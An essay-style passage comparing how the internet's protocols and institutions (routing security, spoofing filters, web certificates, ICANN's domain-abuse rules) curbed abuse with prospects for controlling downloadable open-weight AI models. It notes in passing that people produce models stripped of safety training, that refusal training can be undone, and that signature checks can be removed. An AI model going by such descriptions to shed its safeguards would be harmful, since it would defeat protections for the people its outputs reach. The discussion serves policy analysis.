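# What the governance of the internet's shared protocols teaches about controlling AI models that anyone can download

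## Networks without an owner and models without a recall

The internet is a collection of separately run networks that exchange data by following shared technical rules. No company or government owns all of it, and nobody needs permission to connect to it or offer a new service on it. The people who run its parts have still found ways to limit spam, break up botnets (groups of hijacked computers under one operator's command), suspend fraudulent web addresses and get software flaws repaired. AI models that anyone can download raise a similar problem. Once a developer has published such a model, other people can copy, run and alter it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Whether the methods that limited abuse on the internet could also limit the misuse of these models depends on how each method worked and on how the internet and the models are built.

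### How separate networks make one internet

A protocol is a set of shared technical rules that lets independently owned computers work together. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026) defines the internet as a loose international collaboration of autonomous networks that rests on "voluntary adherence to open protocols". Network operators who ignore a protocol usually break no law, but their machines can no longer exchange data with everyone else's, which is reason enough for most to comply.

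Routing, which moves data from one network to another, works with little central direction. Under the Border Gateway Protocol, each router at a network's edge announces to the routers it connects to directly which blocks of addresses it can reach. A router that receives an announcement compares the path with those it has stored from other neighbours. If the new path is better, the router adopts it and announces it onward, with itself as the next hop. When a neighbour withdraws a path, the router falls back on the best alternative it has stored or, if it has none, announces to its own neighbours that it can no longer reach those addresses. Nobody keeps a master map, and each network has a slightly different view of the internet. According to *BGP in 2025* (2026), an annual review from APNIC, the body that allots internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, about 77,900 networks took part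 in January 2026. A report on RIPE's *routing-wg*, a mailing list for network operators, put the number at 79,532 on 17 October, but from a different vantage point, so the difference is only a rough measure of growth.

The protocol doesn't stop an operator from announcing its addresses as many small blocks, which may save that operator money but obliges everyone else to buy routers with more memory. APNIC describes this as a tragedy of the commons that operators keep in check mostly through enlightened self-interest. Sometimes that is enough. On 1 November 2025 the US Department of Agriculture's network withdrew 3,122 announcements, and the next day it covered its addresses with 23.

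The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the internet's shared protocols. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into network addresses. Domain registrars register those names for the public. Internet providers connect homes and businesses to other networks. Mail providers run the servers that send, receive and filter their customers' email.

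No single organization governs the internet as a whole. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), founded in 1986, has no members. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and more than 7,000 people take part in a typical year. The groups settle questions by "rough consensus" rather than by vote, and equipment makers and network operators then decide whether to adopt the results. The IETF says it does not "control, or even patrol, the Internet".

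In *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, Mark Nottingham counts the lack of a single point of control among the internet's defining features, but he also lists exceptions. The domain name system needs one root, an agreed starting point for looking up names, because otherwise the same name could lead to different places. Email needs no such centre, and anyone may set up a mail server, but anti-spam measures have made running one so laborious that most people leave it to a large provider. If a large provider decides that a small one's mail is unwanted, the small one has little recourse. Nottingham observes that attempts to decentralize control often only move it elsewhere.

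A chokepoint is a service that many harmful uses must pass through and that a few identifiable parties control. Nottingham, writing for himself and not the IETF, mostly regards chokepoints as dangerous, because whoever controls one can monitor people and deny them service, and governments can pressure that party. He grants that chokepoints can also be useful, for instance when a community wants to moderate content. Using one against spammers or people who misuse AI carries both the risks and the benefits.

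### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to any input. A model has open weights when its developer publishes those numbers so that anyone can download, run and alter it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes open weights from open source in the older sense, because many developers who release weights keep back the training data and much of the code. Someone who downloads the weights can therefore change the model but not rebuild it from scratch.

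The user downloads the model's weights as one or more large files. Running the model also requires software that loads the weights and carries out the calculations, and a computer with enough memory to hold them. Depending on the model's size, that may be a home machine or a rented rack of specialised chips. People without the hardware can pay for hosted inference, in which a company runs the model on its own computers and sends back the answers. People also use hosted inference to reach closed models, whose weights the developer does not release.

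Most users don't stop at the original model but go on to derivative models, which people make by altering, compressing or further training a published one. A derivative might follow instructions better in Welsh or be small enough to fit on a laptop. Its maker usually uploads it to a model library, a website that stores and distributes models, of which Hugging Face is the largest, and other people build on it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that the resulting chains of models involve many people and often several countries, which makes it hard to settle who is accountable when a model late in the chain does harm. The paper also reports that people have produced thousands of text models specifically to disable the original's safeguards. Well-meaning users can also weaken a model's safety training without noticing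 while they adapt it to a harmless purpose, as Özcan and colleagues note.

The developer's safeguards for a closed model are mostly outside the model itself. Every request goes through an interface that the company controls, so the company can check who its customers are, filter what goes in and out, look for patterns of misuse and ban users. It can replace a faulty version with a better one, and the next request goes to the new version. It can also withdraw the model altogether. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer in the world.

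Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses these controls over the published copy. It can ship a filter with the model, but users can leave it out. When people run the model themselves, the developer can't see their requests or cut off their access. A corrected version reaches only those who choose to download it, and existing copies keep working even if the developer deletes the original. Anyone who has the weights can also undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, and Casper and colleagues conclude that defenders can at best make this laborious.

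Many developers attach a licence that forbids certain uses of their model. The licence still applies legally after release, but it is a weak control. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's open-weight models, which the licence prohibited. A company that cannot see who is running its model will rarely learn of a breach, and when it does, it may have no court where it can enforce the licence.

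The same facts make open weights valuable. People who have the model on their own machines can study it without asking permission, keep their data to themselves, and go on using a version they rely on after the developer has lost interest. After the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model, for example, outside researchers could run safety studies on a system close to the best then available. Any method that restored a developer's control over published copies would also remove some of that benefit.

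### Four transfer questions

The cases from internet history succeeded or failed for different reasons, which the word "control" obscures. We can distinguish these reasons by asking four questions, which apply as readily to an AI model as to a spam message.

1. Must the harm keep passing through a point that someone controls? A spammer who sells pills has to collect the money, and a few specialised firms process card payments.
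2. Can those on the receiving end refuse it? A mail provider can reject everything that comes from a server it distrusts.
3. Is a new identity costly to get? Someone with a blocked mail server must set up another and persuade other providers to accept its mail.
4. Can anyone repair the harmful thing, or switch it off, after it has spread? In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update that had made its hosted model GPT-4o excessively flattering, but it could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which users were downloading more than three million times a month.

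The word "keep" matters in the question about controlled points because people need some of these points repeatedly and others only once. A pill seller needs a payment processor for every sale, so a processor that refuses does lasting damage. A person who wants an open model needs the model library only once, to download it. After that, the library's decisions affect only later downloaders. But if the person rents computers to run the model, any harmful use passes through the rental company for as long as it lasts.

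Refusal by the receiver has an advantage over the other methods because it requires nothing from the sender. A mail filter that judges messages by where they came from, rather than by how clumsy the prose is, works as well on fraud written by an AI model as on fraud written by a person. Other harms have no receiver who can prevent them by refusing. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and the children whose likenesses appear in it receive nothing that they could block.

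The easier it is to get a new identity, the shorter any refusal lasts. A reputation system accepts or refuses people according to the recorded conduct of their name, address or key, so it does little against someone who can easily discard one name and take another. The usual result is displacement, in which the blocked activity moves to another provider, name or place. A block that displaces activity can still be useful, since moving can be slow and expensive and some people give up. With models, though, moving looks easy. Someone whose upload a library removes can post the same file under another account, or alter it slightly first so that it no longer matches the original exactly.

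Repairs are less effective for downloadable models than for other software because some users do not want them. When researchers find a flaw in a program, they customarily follow coordinated disclosure, which means privately telling those who can fix it and publishing after an agreed delay. This works largely because the owners of vulnerable computers want the repair. If a developer publishes a safer version of a model, honest users may adopt it, but people who use the model for fraud have every reason to keep the old one.

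### Whether control of the file is the right test

In *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, an essay of 30 January 2025, Alec Muffett argues from history that attempts to control copyable things fail. He gives three examples he saw first-hand: the source code of the Unix operating system, cryptography, and ripped music and films. He thinks Unix is the closest to AI. Universities needed the source code for research, so its owner, the telephone company AT&T, and other vendors supplied it under severe legal restrictions. The recipients largely ignored the restrictions and passed copies from hand to hand. This lasted from about 1975 to about 1995, when Linux, a free and open system, became good enough to replace Unix and left little reason to protect the source code. Muffett thinks AI is following the same path faster. In under two years, he writes, the field went from the first leak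 of a large company's private model to hobbyists running a model with 671 billion weights on a $1,500 PC.

Muffett was responding to a report on how companies should protect secret weights from theft. His conclusion, which concerns commerce as much as safety, is that firms and countries that rely on secrecy or regulation to stay ahead will lose to those that give their work away. His point about copying is, if anything, stronger for weights that are already public, because there is no secret left to steal. The history fits less well when the aim is to prevent harm. AT&T and the record companies objected to copying itself, whereas a copied model harms nobody until someone uses it, and that use may involve other people's services. By Muffett's own account, the Unix restrictions also survived the leaks, until a free substitute ended them two decades later.

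Others share this view. Schiffer (2026), in *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*, argues that export controls can no longer determine which country leads in AI. Mark Datysgeld, in February 2026 comments under CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, contrasts language models with the domain name system. One body could govern the domain name system because everyone needs the same root, he observes, but language models have no root and need none. Users can retrain a model, run it at home and "route around policy choices". He also says that the bots troubling the internet in 2026 run on local copies of the Chinese open models Qwen and DeepSeek, not on ChatGPT or Claude, but he gives no figures.

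A common corollary is that banning open models would restrain only people who obey the law. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng to that effect, and replies that opponents of gun control have long made the same argument. The reply is fair in that a law can be worth having even if some people break it. But a smuggler has to move each gun, while a file is easy to copy, so leakage probably matters more for models than for guns.

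In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, published by the legal outlet Lawfare, Joe Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. He argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". In his view, governments can still control the things around the file, though not the file itself. The June order to Anthropic shows how powerful a chokepoint can be, since a single letter to one company made two models unavailable worldwide. It also shows how blunt one can be, since customers with no connection to the government's concern lost access too.

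Others who share Khawam's premise about where control sits draw different policies from it. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) recommends dropping export controls as ineffective and costly, and recognising that the firms which provide access to models are often best placed to act. *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es, July 2026) proposes layers of rules, each aimed at whoever controls a particular decision. It reserves a ban on release for dangers that product safeguards and rules on use could not prevent in time, and concedes that the best argument for such a ban is that no one can undo a release. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), Sharma interprets the Chinese strategy as giving the weights away in order to sell everything around them and control the resulting dependency. If she is right, there are points of control around the file, but governments in Washington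 or Brussels may not hold them.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Datysgeld agrees that governments can still regulate the supply of computing power and the mainstream platforms that distribute models. But he doubts how much this achieves, because it "mostly determines who can operate at scale through official channels" and does not affect what a single machine can do. How much such controls help therefore depends largely on the kind of harm. A fraud operation that runs thousands of conversations day and night needs computers, accounts and a way to get paid, and the provider of any of these may be able to refuse. Someone who needs only one dangerous answer can ask a copy of a model on a home computer without going through anyone who could refuse.

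## Internet standards: one ignored, one adopted slowly, one enforced

Several proposals for controlling open models depend on a shared technical rule, such as requiring every derivative model to state the terms it inherits, or requiring software to refuse a model file without a valid signature. The internet's engineers have written thousands of shared rules but cannot force anyone to follow them. Three of these rules address much the same problem, that one computer can pose as another. Many networks have ignored the rule against forged sender addresses for a quarter of a century. The system for signing routes took more than a decade to cover half of the internet's routes. Almost all website owners follow the rules on certificates, because browsers would otherwise warn their visitors away.

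### How the IETF makes a standard

Anyone may write a proposal, called an Internet-Draft, and ask an IETF working group to adopt it. The group debates and revises the draft, mostly on its public mailing list. The IETF's appointed technical leaders then review the result and check that it has support beyond the group. If it passes, the IETF publishes it as a numbered RFC (Request for Comments).

The engineer Dave Clark summed up the method in 1992 as a rejection of "kings, presidents and voting" in favour of "rough consensus and running code". Running code means that experience with working software counts for more than a tidy design on paper. Rough consensus means that the group has dealt with the objections, however many people raised them. *On Consensus* (Resnick, 2014) argues that a proposal with 100 people in favour and five against may fall short, for example if the five have pointed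 out a security hole and nobody has answered them. A proposal with five in favour and 100 against may reach rough consensus if the 100 turned up only to say no.

The IETF's process doesn't oblige anyone to adopt the resulting standard. *There Are No Standards Police* (Nottingham, 2024) takes its title from what IETF regulars tell newcomers who expect enforcement. Nottingham writes that for every standard that succeeded, hundreds never caught on, and he thinks the internet is better for it. If a committee's approval made a standard compulsory, companies and governments would fight much harder to control the committee. He adds that a standard can become compulsory in practice, since anyone who wants a website has to use the standards that browsers support.

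### Forged sender addresses

The internet carries data in packets, and each packet contains the sender's address and the recipient's. The sending computer fills in both. Networks need only the recipient's address to deliver a packet, so a packet with a false sender's address usually still arrives.

An attacker can therefore flood a server with connection requests that carry made-up return addresses. The server reserves memory for each request while it waits for an answer that never comes, until it has no room for real visitors. If the forged addresses belong to somebody else, the server's replies go to that third party, and an administrator who blocks the apparent source cuts off an innocent network. In April 2019 an attacker scanned the internet using the addresses of large US banks, as Luckie, Beverly and colleagues recount in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*. The addresses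 ended up on blacklists, and people whose security software relied on those lists could no longer reach their banks.

*Network Ingress Filtering* (Ferguson and Senie, 2000), which the IETF published as Best Current Practice 38, sets out a simple remedy. In its example, an internet provider has a customer whose 256 addresses all begin with 204.69.207. The provider's router checks the sender's address on every packet from that customer, forwards the packet if the address is one of the 256, and drops it otherwise. The customer can still forge another address within the range, but the victim then knows which network to complain to.

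The filter works only on the network where the packets start, so a provider that installs it mostly protects other providers. Suppose 100 providers of equal size make up the internet. Filtering costs each provider $10,000 a year, and forged attacks from each provider's customers do $50,000 of damage, spread evenly over all 100. A provider that filters pays $10,000, saves itself $500 and saves the other 99 a total of $49,500. If all 100 filter, each pays $10,000 and avoids $50,000 of damage, but whatever the others do, a provider saves $9,500 by not filtering.

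Luckie and colleagues examined attempts up to 2019 to change this. Between February 2016 and December 2018 they sent 1,877 private emails to networks that had failed their test. After the emails stopped, networks kept fixing the fault at the same rate, so the emails probably achieved nothing. Public pledges did no better. In comparable tests, 25% of the networks that had joined an industry pledge on routing security let forged packets out, against 22% of networks in general. The US National Science Foundation encouraged universities applying for network grants to deal with the problem. Three of the 22 universities that won grants still let forged packets out in 2019, while none of the ten comparison universities did. These groups are too small to prove much, but nothing in them suggests that the request helped.

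The researchers also heard that the US government's rules for buying cloud services had nearly included a filtering requirement. Cloud companies had it removed as "too hard to implement", although many of them sell protection against the attacks it would reduce. The researchers concluded that the remaining networks would probably change only if equipment makers turned the filter on by default.

Progress since then has been slight. CAIDA, a research centre at the University of California, San Diego, tests networks through volunteers, who install a program that tries to send forged packets from their own network. In the 2026 figures in CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing*, 202 of the 777 networks tested from ordinary public addresses (26%) let out forged packets from at least some of their addresses. The share in the year to August 2019 was 25%.

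*Source Address Validation Deployment Status* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an unfinished IETF draft, gives a lower figure, with only 11% of 2,648 networks filtering consistently in January 2026. This is probably too low, because some of the remote tests behind it can detect networks that fail to filter but not networks that succeed. CAIDA's figure depends on which networks have volunteered, so the true share of networks that filter could be well below three-quarters.

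CAIDA also names the offenders in monthly emails to network operators' mailing lists. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Sep 2025* (2025) listed a network called ACS-INTERNET, from which CAIDA had first received forged packets in September 2016. The *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026) recorded the network as fixed by 12 March, nine and a half years after CAIDA first received them.

### Signed routes

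In February 2008 Pakistan's government ordered the country's internet providers to block YouTube. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin explained in *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* (2008) that Pakistan Telecom set up its own machines at YouTube's addresses to receive its customers' requests, when it could have filtered those requests out. On 24 February it announced 256 of those addresses to the outside world, and PCCW Global, one of the companies that connected it to the rest of the internet, passed the announcement on.

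RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking* shows that YouTube was announcing a block of 1,024 addresses that included those 256. When two announcements overlap, routers prefer the narrower one, so traffic to YouTube from around the world went to Pakistan. YouTube responded by announcing still narrower blocks. According to the timeline in CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube*, PCCW withdrew the route and disconnected Pakistan Telecom just before 21:00 UTC. PCCW had never checked whether its customer had any right to the addresses.

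The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) makes such a check possible. The holder of a block of addresses signs a statement that names the network allowed to announce it. Other networks run software that fetches these statements and compares each incoming announcement with them, as *A first look at common RPKI publication practices* (2025) describes. An announcement that contradicts a statement is invalid, and a network can refuse it. Networks have to accept announcements that no statement covers, because refusing them would make large parts of the internet unreachable. If YouTube had signed its addresses and PCCW had checked, PCCW's routers would have dropped the false route.

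Signing helps only once other networks refuse invalid routes, and refusing them does little until many holders have signed. The largest carriers, which connect the other networks to one another, did much to solve this problem. Madory and Snijders (2024) report in *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* that by April 2024 all but one of the carriers that reach the whole internet without paying for a connection were refusing invalid routes. They estimate that an invalid route spreads only a third to a half as far as it otherwise would. In May 2024 signed statements covered more than half of all routes for the first time.

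Coverage has kept rising. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) reports that signed statements covered 1,065,730 of 1,580,470 announced routes on 29 June 2026. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*, from July, reports that China's national registry raised the country's coverage from 4% to 81% in a few months by publishing statements for its main providers. Kentik also finds that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet.

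The incentives differ from those for filtering forged addresses. A company that signs its routes protects its own addresses, and a network that refuses invalid routes keeps its own customers' traffic from being misrouted. But APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that operators often delay refusing invalid routes. They worry that a mistake will make them drop legitimate traffic, and some have old systems that are incompatible with the new checks.

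The checks can also be abused. In January 2024 a hacker used the leaked password "ripeadmin" to log into the Spanish provider Orange España's account at the address registry, then changed the company's signed statements so that its real routes became invalid. Networks around the world rejected those routes, as they should, and one route fell to less than 20% of its normal reach.

RPKI also doesn't verify the full path of a route. Its signed statement names only the network at the start, so an attacker can put the right name there and lie about the rest. A newer kind of statement about who connects to whom would help, but APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) found that only about 0.5% of networks had published one.

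### Web certificates

When someone types a bank's address into a browser, the browser needs to check that the computer responding belongs to the bank. A web certificate is a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular domain name.

1. The site's owner creates a pair of keys, keeps one of them secret, and asks a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for websites, to certify the other.
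2. The authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, for instance by asking for a particular file to appear on the site.
3. The authority sends a draft of the certificate to public Certificate Transparency logs. Nobody can delete an entry from these logs, and each log returns a signed, dated receipt.
4. The authority signs the certificate, and the owner installs it on the site.
5. When a visitor arrives, the browser checks the certificate's domain name, expiry date and receipts. It also checks that the signature leads back to an authority on its root list, the list of authorities that it trusts. If any check fails, the visitor gets a warning in place of the site.

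The logs exist because any authority on the root list can certify any domain, so a careless authority in one country puts every website at risk. Logging lets a domain's owner find out about a false certificate, but doesn't prevent one from being issued.

Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla keep the main root lists. They also belong to the CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers vote on minimum rules, such as how an authority must check an applicant and how long a certificate may last. But the browser makers hold the real power because they control the lists. In 2019 they proposed limiting certificates to about 13 months, and most of the authorities voted against it. Apple then announced that its browser would reject longer-lasting certificates issued from September 2020, and the authorities complied.

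Browser makers have also removed authorities altogether. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google's domains that someone used to spy on people in Iran. The browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities, repeatedly issued improper certificates, some of which were found through the transparency logs. Google and Mozilla withdrew their trust in stages during 2018, because doing so all at once would have broken a great many sites. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor.

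Google's complaint against Entrust in 2024 was a long record of broken rules and unkept promises to improve, not a break-in. Chrome stopped accepting new Entrust certificates that year but kept accepting older ones until they expired. Chrome told them apart by the dates on the log receipts, which an authority cannot easily backdate. In 2025 Google did the same to Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary.

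Removing a certificate authority from browsers' trusted lists is effective for three reasons. A few companies supply nearly all browsers. Visitors leave the checks switched on because a false certificate would hurt them. And a removed authority can't easily return under another name, since a newcomer needs audits and usually years to get onto the lists. But site owners can buy a certificate from another authority in an afternoon. Large mail providers now use their position similarly when they require senders to prove which domain their mail comes from.

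Browsers enforce only a narrow check, though. A certificate shows that a site controls its domain name, not that its operator is honest. A fraudster who registers a name that resembles a bank's can get a valid certificate for it.

### Terms of use that each maker must repeat

Open models' nearest equivalent to a shared rule about misuse is the licence with use restrictions. These restrictions reach the users of a derivative model only if the maker of each derivative repeats them. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often that happens. They collected the records of all 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and used tags, descriptions and names to identify 1,033,781 links between models and their derivatives. They then took the 1,916 original models whose licences forbid certain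 harmful uses and followed their 133,812 descendants for up to ten steps. They classified the licence texts with a set of rules, which agreed with human-checked labels on 95% of a sample of 200.

The visible restrictions disappeared quickly. The researchers fitted a curve in which the share of models still showing a restriction halves with every 1.31 rounds of derivation. On that curve, about 59% of models show one after one round from the original, 35% after two and 12% after four.

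Xu and colleagues also asked whether the public records were sufficient to tell what terms applied to a model. They were sufficient for 38% of models after one step and at times for more than half between two and four steps, but for only 26% at six and 9% at seven. They call seven steps the "governance horizon", the depth beyond which at least 80% of models have records too patchy or unclear to judge.

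The horizon probably matters less than the figure for the first step, because most descendants are only a few steps from an original. A model whose terms can be determined doesn't necessarily comply with them. The study counts a model as judgeable even if its permissive licence contradicts a parent's restrictions. It also measured what makers disclose, not what the law requires, and a restriction that nobody repeats may still bind in court.

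For comparison, Xu and colleagues looked at PyPI, the main public library of Python software. They started from packages under strict licences, which require anyone who builds on the software to pass on the same terms, and scored how strict the licences were further down the chain. The average fell from 1.00 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then levelled off. The two curves measure different things, so the contrast is only suggestive, but their explanation is convincing. The maker of a Python package has to list the packages it relies on in a form a computer can read, whereas a derivative model already contains its parent's abilities and works just as well if its maker never mentions the parent.

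Popular models have similar gaps in their documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all of them (99.6%) had a model card, the page on which a maker describes the model, and 75.2% had some safety information. Often this was only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no account of how the model had been tested. Only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy. The more popular models were no better documented than the rest.

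Even when a developer has a usage policy, it may have no legal force. The Chinese company Alibaba has one for its Qwen models, but the model cards don't mention it, and most of the models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use them for any purpose. Chae and colleagues doubt that a court would enforce restrictions that sit outside the licence. They propose a standard safety card, a common template for use policies, and licences written for open models. These would make the terms clearer, but that would help only with people who intend to follow them.

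The maker of a derivative is in much the same position as the provider who installs the address filter, because stating the terms takes effort and other people get the benefit. Luckie and colleagues' experience with emails and pledges suggests that requests alone will not be enough. Xu and colleagues simulated what a model library might achieve by imposing rules. If models without a stated licence took on the terms of their ancestors, the horizon didn't move until the library had dealt with more than half of them, because many family trees contain no stated terms to inherit. If the library instead required every maker to declare a licence and treated any model still without one as restricted, the horizon moved from seven steps to an average of 19.8 when the library dealt with three-quarters of the models.

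Such a rule would tell honest users what they have agreed to. The simulation covers only whether people can find the terms, not whether they obey them.

### Who would check a signed model

Signatures could tie a model to its maker more firmly than a description on a web page. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing models. It computes a fingerprint of each model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and the maker signs the list of fingerprints. The tool can also record the signature in a public log much like the ones for web certificates. The chip company Nvidia signs the models it publishes in its catalogue. Xu and colleagues propose also passing signed records of a model's ancestry and licence terms from one derivative to the next, though they describe the technology as immature.

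The history of RPKI shows that signing has little effect until someone rejects what fails the check. A model library could require a valid signature for every upload. It already decides which models to remove, and its size gives it roughly the same advantage as browser makers. But people need the library only once, to download the model, and they can get the same file elsewhere.

The programs that load a model onto a computer look more like browsers, since they run every time someone loads a model. They could refuse unsigned files by default, and most users would probably leave that setting alone. This would protect people from a tampered copy passed off as the original, where the user is the potential victim, as with a false bank website. It would do little against misuse, because a person who wants a model to write fraudulent emails has no reason to keep the check and could delete it from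 the many programs that are open source.

For that kind of user, a company that sells hosted inference is the closest match to the browser. Its customers can't switch off its checks, and it could accept only models from makers it has verified and drop makers that break the rules. But unlike a web visitor, a customer who meets a refusal may willingly switch to a less strict company or run the model at home.

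Penalties for model makers would also require identities that are hard to replace. Browser makers supervise a limited number of certificate authorities, each with a business to lose. A model library would face millions of accounts that are free to open. It could rely on intermediaries that vouch for makers and, like certificate authorities, lose that role if they vouch carelessly. Even then, an intermediary could confirm who a maker is much more easily than what the model will do.

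A signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a file and that nobody has changed the file since. It doesn't show that the key's owner was the one who used it, as Orange España found with its routes. It also doesn't show whether the training data contained something dangerous or whether the model will refuse harmful requests. Someone who strips out a model's safeguards can sign the result, and the signature will be valid. Compressing a model to fit on a laptop changes its fingerprints, so the new file needs a new signature from whoever compressed it. Some makers train a new model on an old one's answers, and the two may then have no files in common, leaving only the maker's word to link them.

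## Domain names: contracts, suspensions and their limits

A web certificate shows that a site controls its domain name, so a fraudulent site can have one too. The organisations that hand out domain names can do more against fraud, because they can switch off a site's name for everybody at once. They hold this power through a chain of contracts, which has gaps.

### From the root to the registrar

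When someone types www.example.org into a browser, the computer asks a server called a resolver for the numeric address behind that name. The resolver usually belongs to the person's internet provider. If it has no recent answer stored, it looks up the address in three steps.

1. It asks a root server. Root servers know only the endings, such as .org and .de, and which servers are responsible for each.
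2. It asks a server for .org, which belongs to the .org registry, the organisation that keeps the list of all names under that ending. This server replies with the name servers for example.org, the machines that answer for that one name.
3. It asks one of the name servers for the numeric address, passes the address to the browser and keeps a copy for a while.

The registrar that sold the name has no part in the lookup. It passes the buyer's choice of name servers to the registry, and it can later tell the registry to withhold them. Step 2 then fails for every resolver once the stored copies expire. The site's files are still on their server, but almost nobody can find them. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) describes two other options, in which the registry deletes the name or points it at a name server of its own.

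Data can travel without any central body, but names work only if everyone starts from the same root. Other roots have existed. In comments on CircleID, Chris McElroy recalls people who created domain endings on them, and says visitors could see sites with those endings only if they changed the settings on their own computers. He complains that ICANN later invited others to apply for the same endings, at a cost of about $180,000. Whoever runs the root that everyone uses can do that. Datysgeld replied that it doesn't matter that other roots exist, because "you need to pick one".

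### Power by contract

The root listed 1,591 endings in July 2024. For the generic ones, such as .com and .shop, ICANN signs a contract with each registry. Companies that want to sell generic names, called registrars, must show ICANN that they are financially and technically sound to be accredited. Their customers must accept the registrar's terms. A rule that ICANN writes into its contracts with registries and registrars can therefore reach millions of buyers who have never heard of ICANN. A registrar that breaks its contract can lose the right to sell generic names. According to ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Report* (2026), ICANN sent termination notices to eleven registrars in April 2026.

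Country endings such as .nl and .de largely fall outside this system. Nosyk and colleagues explain that these endings count as national resources, so their registries have no contract with ICANN about abuse and instead follow local law and their own policies. Country endings account for about 35% of all domain names.

This gap hasn't made country endings worse in general. The consulting firm Interisle's annual study, *Phishing Landscape 2024*, found that country endings had 15% of the names reported for phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or money by posing as someone they trust). New generic endings, which ICANN's contracts do cover, had 42% of the phishing names but only 10% of all names. Some country registries are unusually strict. Denmark's checks buyers' identities, and the Dutch and Belgian ones use machine learning to flag suspicious names at registration. But if a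 country registry chooses not to check anything, ICANN has no contract it can use to require checks.

### The duty to act on abuse

ICANN's contracts used to expect registrars to deal with abuse complaints without defining how or how fast. Amendments that took effect on 5 April 2024 require registrars and generic registries to act when they have good evidence of abuse. According to ICANN's *New Report* (2024), the duty covers malware, botnets, phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting people from a real site to a fake one), and spam that delivers any of these. It does not cover pirated films, counterfeit handbags, or spam that only sells pills.

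The list is deliberately narrow. A group of large registries and registrars had adopted the same five harms in a voluntary framework in 2019. CircleID's *Achieving Multi-Stakeholder Progress on DNS Abuse* (2022) credits such definitions with helping people at ICANN separate technical abuse from abusive content, and so make progress on technical abuse.

Even phishing doesn't always justify a suspension. If a criminal has broken into a florist's website and hidden a fake bank page there, suspending the domain name would punish the florist. Nosyk and colleagues point out that the hosting company or the site's manager has to clean up such cases.

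Early results looked good. *ICANN's anti-abuse measures look to be having the desired effect*, by the Dutch registry SIDN, reports that the share of abuse reports leading to successful intervention rose from 84% to 94% by the end of 2024. ICANN opened 192 investigations in the first six months. By April 2026 it had opened nearly 530 and resolved more than 480, and the investigations had helped deal with over 25,000 domain names, according to *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026), the registrar NiceNIC's summary of ICANN's update.

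Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* (2026) counted 2.3 million names registered for phishing in the year to April 2026. ICANN deals directly with very few names by comparison, which suggests that its own enforcement works, if at all, by getting registrars to meet their obligations. The comparison understates the effect of the amendments, since registrars suspend many names without ICANN stepping in.

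ICANN closed 14,018 abuse complaints between July 2025 and June 2026, 97% of them as invalid (ICANN, 2026). May accounted for 6,000 of the invalid complaints, but without that month the share is still about 95%. ICANN checks whether a complaint falls within the contract and, if so, whether the registrar met its obligations. It doesn't examine whether the name is really being used for phishing. Under ICANN's *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026), staff also plan to look for breaches that complaints and audits miss.

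Governments want ICANN to do more. GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2026), a briefing for the committee through which governments advise ICANN, asks ICANN to re-examine the 15 days that registrars have to verify a buyer's contact details. In *Submission of Interisle research report*, Interisle's Rose and Aaron (2026) told ICANN's chair that security companies had already blocklisted 10% of all generic domain names registered in 2025. However, a participant on an ICANN mailing list (2026) compared blocklists to hearsay and would use them only to pick out names to examine more closely.

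### What attracts abusers to a registrar

ICANN sponsored the INFERMAL study to find out why phishers prefer some registrars to others, and the research company KOR Labs carried it out. Nosyk and colleagues started with 534,000 phishing links reported between August 2023 and January 2024. To leave out hacked sites, they kept only domain names that were less than 90 days old when reported and that a registrar or registry suspended within the following month. They could match 14,474 of these with price and service data from 31 registrars.

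They then counted the phishing names for each combination of registrar and ending, such as GoDaddy and .com. A regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant, linked these features to the counts:

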